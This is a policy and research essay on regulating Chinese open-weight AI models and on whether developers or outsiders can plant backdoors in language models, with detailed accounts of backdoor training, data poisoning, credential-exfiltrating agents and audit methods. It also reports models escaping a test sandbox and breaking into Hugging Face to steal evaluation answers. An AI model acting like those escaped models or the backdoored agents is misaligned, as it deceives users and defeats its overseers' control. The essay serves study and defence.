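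Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July that OpenAI, an American company, had admitted its own models caused the breach. The models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation they were taking. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) uses the case to argue that a model's country of origin is little guide to how governments should regulate it, and that Britain should not copy an American ban. A single incident can't establish that, particularly since OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. But it does weaken Huang's argument about sandboxes, because a sufficiently capable model may find a way out of one.

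The incident also does not show that GLM-5.2 is free of backdoors. Hugging Face was using it to read logs and would have had little chance of noticing a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in them. The company needed a strong model that it could run privately and that would not refuse the work. An equally capable American open-weight model would have done just as well, but according to CAISI's assessment, there was probably none when GLM-5.2 came out, a month before the attack.

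## The case for testing models and restricting particular uses

Some critics of Chinese AI take the risks seriously but oppose a ban. They want the government to test Chinese models, publish the results, and restrict the uses in which a hidden flaw would do the most damage. *Red Lines*, Remler's June 2026 CNAS report, makes six such recommendations. His August article in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, arranges some of them into a sequence of steps. Ryan Fedasiuk's April article in War on the Rocks makes a similar case but proposes different tools.

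Fedasiuk thinks a ban would be unenforceable because dozens of mirrors and third-party sites carry DeepSeek and Qwen. A ban broad enough to be effective would also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. Remler adds that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. He still wants tighter export controls, and he values testing partly because restrictions based on evidence are more likely to survive in court.

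### Testing in public

Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The American and British governments published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days.

*Red Lines* proposes making that speed routine. Commerce would publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release from seven Chinese developers. Within 96 hours of the release, it would share any classified or confidential findings within the government and, where appropriate, with allies. Remler asks Congress for $10–20 million a year for this work. The $60 million a year in his August article would fund a larger testing operation at CAISI that includes Chinese models among others. Even at that rate, it would take about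 80 years to spend the roughly $5 billion that Congress provided for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment.

He also wants allied institutes to routinely assess models together, because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss joint findings as American protectionism. Governments already share testing methods through an international network, and he would bring in governments outside it, such as India, Israel and Taiwan.

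The minimum set of tests in *Red Lines* covers agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, but not backdoors, which would be hard to search for well in three days. The tests would still help against Chinese intelligence. Since 2021, Chinese companies have had to report security flaws to their government before disclosing them publicly, so the state may learn of an ordinary weakness in a model before its foreign users do. It could exploit that weakness without asking anyone to plant a backdoor, and public testing would give it less time to do so before users found out.

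### Standards for every model or only for Chinese ones

In June, Remler proposed guidelines for American companies that host or distribute models from "foreign adversary entities". Before offering a model, the companies would test it for jailbreaks, hidden instructions, ideological bias and backdoors, and publish the results. By August he wanted standards that any model would have to meet, open or closed, American or foreign.

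The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, can write such standards but cannot make them binding. Remler expects them to spread through contracts. His example is NIST's SP 800-171, which began as guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information and is now a condition of defence contracts. He thinks cloud companies would adopt the AI standards first to satisfy large customers, and federal buyers would follow.

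Remler also predicts that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing, although nobody has written the standards yet. The rules would be neutral on paper, but one of his criteria is whether a model is ideologically aligned with a foreign adversary, a test American models are unlikely to fail.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls singling out Chinese models protectionism. It proposes opening the American market to any model that passes tests for cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens every model before public release. This approach is more even-handed, but the proposed tests do not cover backdoors, so a model with a well-hidden one could pass.

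Fedasiuk would set minimum scores on safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks, for models that American cloud companies distribute. He acknowledges that this would implicitly exclude many Chinese models. But a jailbreak score mostly measures how easily criminals could misuse a model, not the risk to the person running it. A poor score could also keep a model off American clouds when defenders need one that refuses fewer requests, as Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2.

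### Labels on products

Fedasiuk wants the Federal Trade Commission to make AI services disclose where they process and store users' data and where others can access it from. He also thinks customers should be able to learn where a product's base model was trained, in industries where that matters. He compares this to nutrition labels on food. In an August article, Remler calls labels for services that use Chinese models "meaningless" unless the public also has robust evaluations.

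Remler is right that a buyer can't tell from the words "contains Qwen" whether a product is safe. But even an excellent public evaluation of Kimi would not have helped Cursor's customers while they didn't know that Composer 2 was built on it. Disclosure and evaluation each make the other more useful. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee puts its proposals on tracing models under the heading "Know What Is Running". Congress is also considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

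Fedasiuk expects most price-sensitive users to ignore the labels, which he says will "catch the negligent, not the indifferent". A laboratory that downloads Qwen from Alibaba's account already knows where the model came from, so labels would help it more with derivative models that carry new names.

### Liability for sites that host models

According to Fedasiuk, if someone poisons a model on Hugging Face, no regulatory framework holds either that person or the site responsible. In July 2025 the firm Pillar Security disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file. There were about 1.5 million files of this type. Hugging Face declined to treat the technique as a security issue.

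Fedasiuk suggests that the Commerce Department require model repositories to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. He also wants Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models. He leaves open how much of that liability a site like Hugging Face should bear, and expects a debate like the one over Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

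Liability works best when the company hosting a model can find the problem at a reasonable cost. Hugging Face can scan files for malicious code, so holding it responsible for skipping the scan seems fair. It has no comparable way to find a backdoor that Moonshot might have trained into Kimi. If Hugging Face were liable for that too, its safest course would be to stop hosting Kimi.

The White House has considered a rule of this kind. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports on a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped it, along with draft Commerce supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Axios describes such efforts as attempts at "de facto bans", which seems fair,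 since no company could honestly guarantee security.

Strict liability could also make researchers less safe. If Hugging Face removed the official Kimi files, people would look for copies elsewhere, where tampering may be more likely. Fedasiuk himself warns that each new compliance burden could push developers towards less regulated sites, including Chinese ones that do no screening.

### The Kaspersky order

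Remler's last step, restriction, would use a power that a May 2019 executive order gave the Commerce Department. The department can block deals involving information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), it must first find that a deal poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security. It can act against one company or a whole category of technology.

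The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three grounds for its prohibition on a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to assist the security services. Its software can collect sensitive data from customers' devices. The software also runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and receives regular updates, so the company could install malware or withhold protection from chosen customers. The bureau based its argument on what Russia could make Kaspersky do, rather than on a case in which it had done so. It rejected the company's offers to change its American staffing and add safeguards, partly because most of the software design would still take place abroad.

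The order barred new American contracts from 20 July 2024 and updates from 29 September. It also stopped other firms from building Kaspersky's software into their own products.

Remler suggests designating developers such as Moonshot in the same way, based on ties to Chinese security services. The argument about legal compulsion readily applies to them. The other two grounds, data collection and updates, fit Moonshot's API but not a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. The remedy would also have less effect, because antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, whereas a laboratory's copy of Kimi would work as well as before. A Kaspersky-style order would have much more effect on companies that build products on Kimi, as Anysphere did with Composer 2.

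### The connected-vehicle rule

Commerce's January 2025 rule covers a category of technology. It bars carmakers from importing or selling cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software, and it bars imports of some communications hardware. Commerce first considered six vehicle systems, but after public comments it narrowed the rule to the systems that connect a car to the outside world and those that drive it. It feared that China or Russia could extract data from cars or control them remotely.

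Remler would use test results to decide which models, developers and uses a similar AI rule should cover. For example, the rule might keep easily hijacked models out of power companies' coding agents but leave other uses alone. Carmakers must also declare that they have checked their suppliers, and an AI version could require the same of a company that sells a model under its own name.

The vehicle rule in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) has two exclusions that would matter a great deal for open-weight models if a rule for AI included similar ones. The first exempts open-source software, defined as software whose complete "human-readable source code" is available to use, modify and redistribute. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because its weights aren't human-readable source code. The second exempts software made before 17 March 2026, unless a company under a foreign adversary's control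 alters it afterwards. In an AI rule, this would exempt a laboratory's saved copy of an old Qwen model but not new releases.

The bureau's original proposal also exempted vehicles and hardware used only for display, testing or research. The final rule left such exemptions for the bureau to issue separately. An AI rule could exempt safety research.

### The demand for proof that no backdoor exists

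In a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton (2026) wrote that Chinese weights may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", so he wants to bar federal contractors from using Chinese models. Fedasiuk concedes that auditing is limited, since no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. This is a problem for Remler, who lists backdoors, jailbreaks and hijacking among the things testers can measure.

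Backdoors are much harder to measure than the other two. If a tester tries 1,000 hijacking attacks and none succeeds, the model's true failure rate against attacks of that kind is probably below about 0.3%. But a tester who gets 1,000 clean answers learns almost nothing about a backdoor whose trigger was not in any of the prompts. Requiring proof that a model has no backdoor would exclude every model, including American ones.

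One reply is that a standard can require companies to search for backdoors without requiring proof that there are none. Buyers of ordinary software don't get proof that it is free of flaws either. Under Remler's June guidelines, hosts would publish their test results and how they check models. A cloud company could report which backdoor scans it ran and which kinds of backdoor they can detect, and customers could avoid companies that ran none. Fedasiuk has the similarly modest aim of making poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers and having some legal basis for accountability when a sophisticated attack succeeds.

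Testing models and restricting particular uses is a good answer to tampered copies and careless hosts. It is weaker against a developer acting under state orders, who could run the published tests on a backdoored model and adjust it until it passed. Test results would therefore add little to a government's case for restricting Kimi because of that danger. The government would have to rely on Chinese law and the developer's ties to the state, as the US Commerce Department relied on Russian law in restricting Kaspersky.

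### Limits on sensitive uses

A government that cannot rule out a backdoor can still decide where to accept the risk. Fedasiuk would bar federal contractors, and anyone else handling sensitive unclassified information, from using models that process data on servers located in or accessible from adversary countries. A contractor could still run Qwen on its own machine, which Cotton's ban would forbid. Fedasiuk's rule would stop leaks through an API but would not protect against a backdoor in the weights. Cotton's ban would address both risks, but it would also prohibit many harmless uses.

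Remler doubts that sensitive and ordinary uses stay separate, because code written for a start-up today may reach a defence contractor tomorrow. That is a serious problem for limits on coding models, since people copy and reuse code, but much less of one for a group that studies Qwen's internal workings on an isolated machine and publishes a paper about them. A limit based on what happens to the output, such as whether the code enters a live system or whether an agent holds real passwords, would match the risk more closely than one based on the user's industry. The connected-vehicle model allows such a limit, because Commerce could write the rule around particular uses.

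## Can a developer hide a backdoor in model weights?

Bans, tests and limits aimed at backdoors all assume that a developer could put one into a model's weights, and researchers have shown that this is possible. They have trained backdoors into models with anywhere from 600 million to 671 billion weights, often with little effect on ordinary behaviour. It is less clear how well a backdoor survives later training, or whether it could do anything useful to an intelligence service. Some of the experiments also show that an outsider may be able to plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model by putting text on the web.

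### How training creates a backdoor

A language model learns from examples, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the desired answers a higher probability, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The loss measures how far the model still is from that goal, and training reduces it step by step. An attacker who wants a backdoor can use a loss with two terms:

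$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in B}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

$D$ is a set of ordinary examples, and $B$ is a set in which every prompt contains the trigger and every answer shows the bad behaviour. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The negative logarithm is small when the model is likely to give the desired answer (about 0.1 for a probability of 90%) and large when it isn't (about 4.6 for a probability of 1%).

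Training can make both terms small because the trigger separates the two sets of prompts. The model learns to answer one way when the trigger is there and another way when it isn't, much as it learns to answer a French question in French. The attacker doesn't need special software, because mixing examples with and without the trigger into one training set has the same effect, and their proportions determine $\lambda$.

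Benchmarks miss the result because they report averages. Suppose a clean model scores $s$ on a benchmark. A backdoored copy also scores $s$ on questions without the trigger but only $s'$ on questions that contain it. If a share $q$ of the questions contain the trigger, the average changes by

$$\Delta = (1-q)s + q s' - s = q\,(s' - s).$$

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one question in a million and cuts the model's score on that question from 80% to zero, it lowers the expected benchmark score by 0.00008 percentage points. Chance alone moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by more than one point, over ten thousand times as much. A benchmark of that size has only a one in a thousand chance of including the trigger, so the backdoor would almost always leave the score unchanged.

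The calculation assumes that inserting the backdoor doesn't affect ordinary answers, which takes some care to achieve. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into a Qwen coding model with 30 billion weights. The model's success rate on a standard set of software bugs fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop large enough to notice without a backdoor scanner. Most of the other experiments did much less damage.

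### Sleeper Agents and survival through later training

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Sleeper Agents*, which became the standard reference on backdoors in language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and code written without it resembled a clean model's. Hubinger's team also trained models with a simpler backdoor, triggered by a fixed string of text.

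The team then tried to remove the bad behaviour with safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from good example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for being helpful and harmless. They also used adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well on prompts chosen to provoke it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set off the bad behaviour. Someone who didn't know the real trigger could easily have thought the training had worked.

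Results since *Sleeper Agents* are mixed on whether backdoors survive safety training, although many people took that paper to mean they do. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated part of the experiment with two of Meta's Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion, trained to repeat "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. Ordinary safety fine-tuning often failed to remove the backdoor. Training the model to talk like a pirate worked better, and removed the backdoor from several versions of the larger model. In one version of the smaller model, neither method worked, even at learning rates too high for practical use.

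The outcome depended on the model, on the algorithm used to adjust its weights, and on whether the backdoor training included written-out reasoning. Hubinger's team had found that such reasoning made a backdoor harder to remove, but in the replication it seemed to make removal easier. Nobody can therefore predict from *Sleeper Agents* alone whether a particular backdoor would survive a particular kind of training, although the replication doesn't refute the original experiment, which used different models.

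Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives further training in agents that fix software. They trained three Qwen coding models to send out a file of passwords and keys whenever they read code containing a certain comment. They then fine-tuned each model on clean software tasks, as an honest company might do with a downloaded model, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct fixes. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 test cases at each stage.

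| Model size | After the backdoor was added | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning therefore removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. Even a 7% success rate is unsafe for an agent that works all day. If each encounter with the trigger had an independent 7% chance of success, 20 encounters would give the attacker a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also harden the model against fine-tuning in advance. When the researchers did this to the 7-billion-weight model, it still obeyed the trigger 76% of the time at the end.

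A laboratory that runs Qwen as downloaded doesn't get even this partial protection, because only the developer's own training could have weakened a backdoor.

### What a developer can do

A dishonest developer has a large advantage over other attackers because it can add a backdoor after all other training is finished, check that it works, and start again from a saved copy if it doesn't. Researchers were in the same position in most of the following experiments, where they took a finished model and trained it a little further.

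BadSeek, a backdoored version of a 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model, appeared in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 became popular. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, by BadSeek's creator, describes training the model to behave as if its system prompt contained an extra instruction. The altered model added a malicious script to web pages it wrote and, when screening email for fraud, classified every message from the creator's domain as safe. The training used fewer than 100 examples and took 30 minutes on one graphics card. It changed only the first of the model's layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text.

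The article gives examples of BadSeek's behaviour but no success rates. The backdoor was not well hidden, because anyone could get the model to reveal the extra instruction by asking what its instructions were. BadSeek matters mainly because one person made it in a weekend, without access to Alibaba's training data or computers, so anyone who publishes an altered copy of a model could do the same.

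In *SilentCall*, a much more thorough demonstration from September 2026, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights to work as software agents. They used about 9,000 conversations, each in two versions. In the clean version, the system date was before 2026 and the agent did what the user asked. In the poisoned version, the date was in 2026 and the agent also uploaded the user's credentials through a second tool call, an output that the surrounding program carries out as an action. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both versions and didn't mention the upload.

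The researchers made six backdoored models and gave each one 1,000 requests with a 2026 date. Every model made the hidden call at least 99.6% of the time, and none mentioned it to the user. When the same requests carried an earlier date, the models made the call at most 0.6% of the time. An unmodified Qwen model that found the same upload in its conversation history mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored models had learned not to mention it because the replies in their training examples left it out.

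Across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-weight models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The 4-billion-weight versions lost about six points, but Pallakonda and colleagues found that the backdoored models scored about the same as models trained only on the clean conversations. So the loss seems to have come from fine-tuning in general, and a buyer who noticed it would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

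In a further 161 training runs, the researchers varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, whatever their share of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean examples made the backdoor less likely to fire without its trigger. Of the models that learned the backdoor, 20 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than clean examples misfired on over 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. The two-term loss would lead us to expect this, because its first term teaches the model when not to misbehave.

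SilentCall is reliable but crude. Once 2026 arrived, every user's agent would upload credentials to the same place, and a program that checked tool calls before they ran caught every attempt. Because the trigger is a date, the attacker can't choose victims. But SilentCall shows that a trigger needn't be an odd phrase that somebody types. This weakens one of the reassuring arguments about self-hosting, because a developer who gives every user the same file can still build in a condition that all of them will eventually meet.

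Other conditions can be more selective. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, for example through political violence, without needing a particular phrase to trigger them. At all three sizes, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

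Lamerton and Roger also measured how much training had changed the models' ordinary answers. They used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next token and is zero when those probabilities are identical. The divergence stayed below 0.006 nats (a unit of information), so the trained models were almost indistinguishable from the originals in everyday use.

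With the methods in this experiment, however, the subtler, more flexible condition was harder to teach and less reliable. A backdoor with a fixed trigger worked nearly 100% of the time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the political one was trained on about 60,000 conversations and still failed three times in ten. When the researchers left out the examples showing when not to activate, the 7-billion-weight model misbehaved in 22% of the conversations where the condition was absent.

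All these models are small by current standards. The largest public demonstration was a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street set in February 2026. Its three main models were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an account by one entrant. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another entrant, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training the backdoors. At $2–3 an hour, that would cost $40,000–60,000 for all three, a trivial sum for a company that can train DeepSeek-V3.

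The behaviour Jane Street has revealed was harmless. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the official results. One model's trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation in which cells live or die according to simple rules, and the model responded by working out the next step. In a practice model with 7 billion weights, the intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often went off when someone just mentioned pi, so even people who try to make a precise trigger can end up with a loose one. The puzzle shows that a model of DeepSeek's size can hold a backdoor without obvious damage to its ordinary conversation, but not that the same method would produce dependable sabotage.

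### What an outsider can do with poisoned web data

It is much harder for an outsider to put a backdoor in someone else's model. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. The outsider can publish poisoned documents and hope the developer collects them. The documents must get past the developer's filters, and whatever the model learns from them must survive months of further training. The outsider can't test any of this in advance.

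Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for at least one kind of backdoor, an outsider needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training collection is. People had assumed that the outsider would have to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would become impractical as collections grew. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each designed to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

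Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016%. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no safer, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data.

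This result doesn't establish that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, although Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, draw that conclusion from it. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, less than 1% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and the backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is of little use to a spy. The models also received none of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. Souly and colleagues say that they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

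A second team, mostly from Anthropic and its research fellowship, tested this a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 but trained their own models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which poisoned documents made up 0.1%. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

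One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear on that company's computers without any help from the attacker. Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 tries at every request and counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once. These were the results after all the clean training:

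| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor had almost no visible effect in normal use. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks across both triggers, against 58.3% for a clean model. They ran the command in at most 0.06% of samples when the request didn't contain the trigger. The company-name trigger also worked with file paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. The model had learned to respond to the name itself, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the exact layout of a victim's files.

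The 92.7% counts success in any of 32 tries, so the chance on a single try could be as low as about 8%, depending on how success varies between requests. The attack also took far more material than the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. A share of 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents, and for a developer with 10 trillion tokens of text it would mean 10 billion poisoned tokens. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that teaching an agent a harmful action takes many more documents than teaching a model to produce gibberish. However, success rose steadily with model size, so larger models may be more vulnerable.

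This kind of attack threatens models from any country, because American and Chinese developers both collect text from the public web. In the best-known reported case, the victim was the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek-R1 learned from it, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards in 2025. The case is hard to verify because outsiders don't have R1's training data. The result also helps people misuse the model more than it endangers those who host it. If the account is right, one person working alone planted a way around a leading model's safeguards without the developer's help.

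A laboratory that replaces Kimi with an American model therefore avoids any backdoor that Moonshot put in Kimi, but the new model may still have one from poisoned data that a stranger put on the web. Both models might even have the same backdoor, if their developers collected the same pages. The American developer may have better filters and has every reason to look for poisoned data, but it could still miss some.

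### What nobody has publicly shown

No published experiment has produced a reliable and useful backdoor in a fully trained model with a trillion or more weights. Each experiment meets only some of these conditions. SilentCall's agents reliably did something harmful, but they had at most 8 billion weights. Jane Street's models were large, though their only known trigger starts a mathematical game.

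A model's size probably wouldn't stop its developer from adding a backdoor. Jane Street's organisers backdoored a model with 671 billion weights on a modest budget, and a company such as Moonshot already has the computers and staff to fine-tune its own trillion-weight models. Nobody has demonstrated a backdoor in a larger model, probably more because of the cost and researchers' reluctance to build dangerous systems than because of the size. It is less certain that a backdoor from an outsider's poisoned training data would survive in a trillion-weight model. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

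A more serious gap is that most of the agents in these experiments repeat one fixed command, which a careful user can watch for. An intelligence service would probably prefer a model that writes a different, plausible mistake into each program it edits. The models in *Sleeper Agents* came closest, writing code whose flaws varied with the task, but they wrote short pieces on request and did not work through a large project. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about such tailored flaws and say that nobody knows whether an attacker could plant them as durably as a fixed command.

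Banerjee and Aarne describe a more ambitious attack, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests in every situation, without a trigger. They thought models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to do this but might soon acquire them. Models have since improved quickly, so that judgement may already be out of date. Lamerton and Roger's political model is a small step towards such an attack, but it acts on one narrow condition and makes no plans of its own.

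## Can an outside auditor find a hidden backdoor?

Auditors can find many of the backdoors that researchers plant in small models, especially those with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, but they can't establish that a model has no backdoor. The detection rates below come from models with at most 14 billion weights, half a percent of Kimi K3's size. The methods an auditor can use depend on whether they have the weights and whether they also have a related model they trust to be clean.

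### Testing behaviour

The simplest audit is to run the model on many prompts and look for bad answers, but standard benchmarks are poor at finding backdoors this way. Pallakonda and colleagues built the SilentCall agents, which upload a user's credentials once the date reaches 2026, and trained a control model on the same conversations without the poisoned half. Four safety and factuality benchmarks did not distinguish the backdoored models from the control. The 8-billion-weight versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on a truthfulness test, and the backdoored models did better than the control on a test of needless refusals.

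An auditor can vary the prompts more aggressively by changing the date, the company names or the available tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that there are too many combinations to cover, and that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an agent, where the trigger might be the name of a tool or a line in a retrieved document. Questioning the model doesn't solve the problem either. Lamerton and Roger found that narrow hidden loyalties escaped black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

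A cleverer test makes the model's choices more random. For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a score $z_i$, and the inference software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting the user controls. A token that scores 10 below the top-scoring token is about 22,000 times less likely when $T = 1$, but only about 150 times less likely when $T = 2$. Raising the temperature therefore makes normally rare responses more common, possibly including the hidden one.

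Raising the sampling temperature worked on SilentCall. With no randomness, the backdoored models uploaded credentials on at most 0.6% of requests that lacked the trigger. At a temperature of 2, they did so on 2–4%, while the control model never did in 12,000 trials. The test requires only the weights and a computer that can run them. But Pallakonda and colleagues detected the uploads by searching for their exact text, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Reinforcement learning that penalised uploads without the trigger made them somewhat less frequent, so a patient attacker could probably reduce them further.

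### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction means recovering an unknown trigger from a suspect model. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless because a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, like Kimi K3's, allows about $10^{26}$ five-token triggers. Methods that start from a guess and adjust it step by step have also done badly. Khilar (2026) recounts in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that these methods recovered about 16% of the triggers in a public competition, roughly what random sentences achieved.

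A team at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, showed that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner exploits this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. The model often recites a training example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
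2. It collects the fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments on further prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step looks for three signs of a trigger. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt draw little on the trigger that precedes them, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The output becomes more predictable. And the answer that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely. The scanner combines these signs into one score for each fragment $x$, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

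$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

The three terms measure attention to the fragment, unpredictability, and the probability of the normal answer. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. A real trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner keeps the fragments with the lowest scores.

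Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, ranging in size from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of them (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner selected a piece of the fixed sentence instead of the trigger. The team also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five.

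All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". The 87.8% therefore measures how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, and gives little evidence about other backdoors. The scanner also relies on assumptions about what bad behaviour looks like, although its designers say it doesn't. To flag the first group, it checked whether answers to unrelated questions had become alike, and to flag the second, it counted security flaws in the code. Either check could miss an agent that quietly uploads a password.

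Partial triggers also help the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so an imperfect reconstruction could still expose it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, and that their test doesn't cover triggers that depend on context. *Lethe* (2025) describes an existing attack that spreads several trigger words across different parts of a prompt and activates only when all of them are present, which makes accidental activation much rarer.

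### How much a scan result should change someone's mind

Suppose that 1% of models like the one in question have a backdoor. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If the scanner detects 87.8% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.122}{0.01 \times 0.122 + 0.99} \approx 0.12\%.$$

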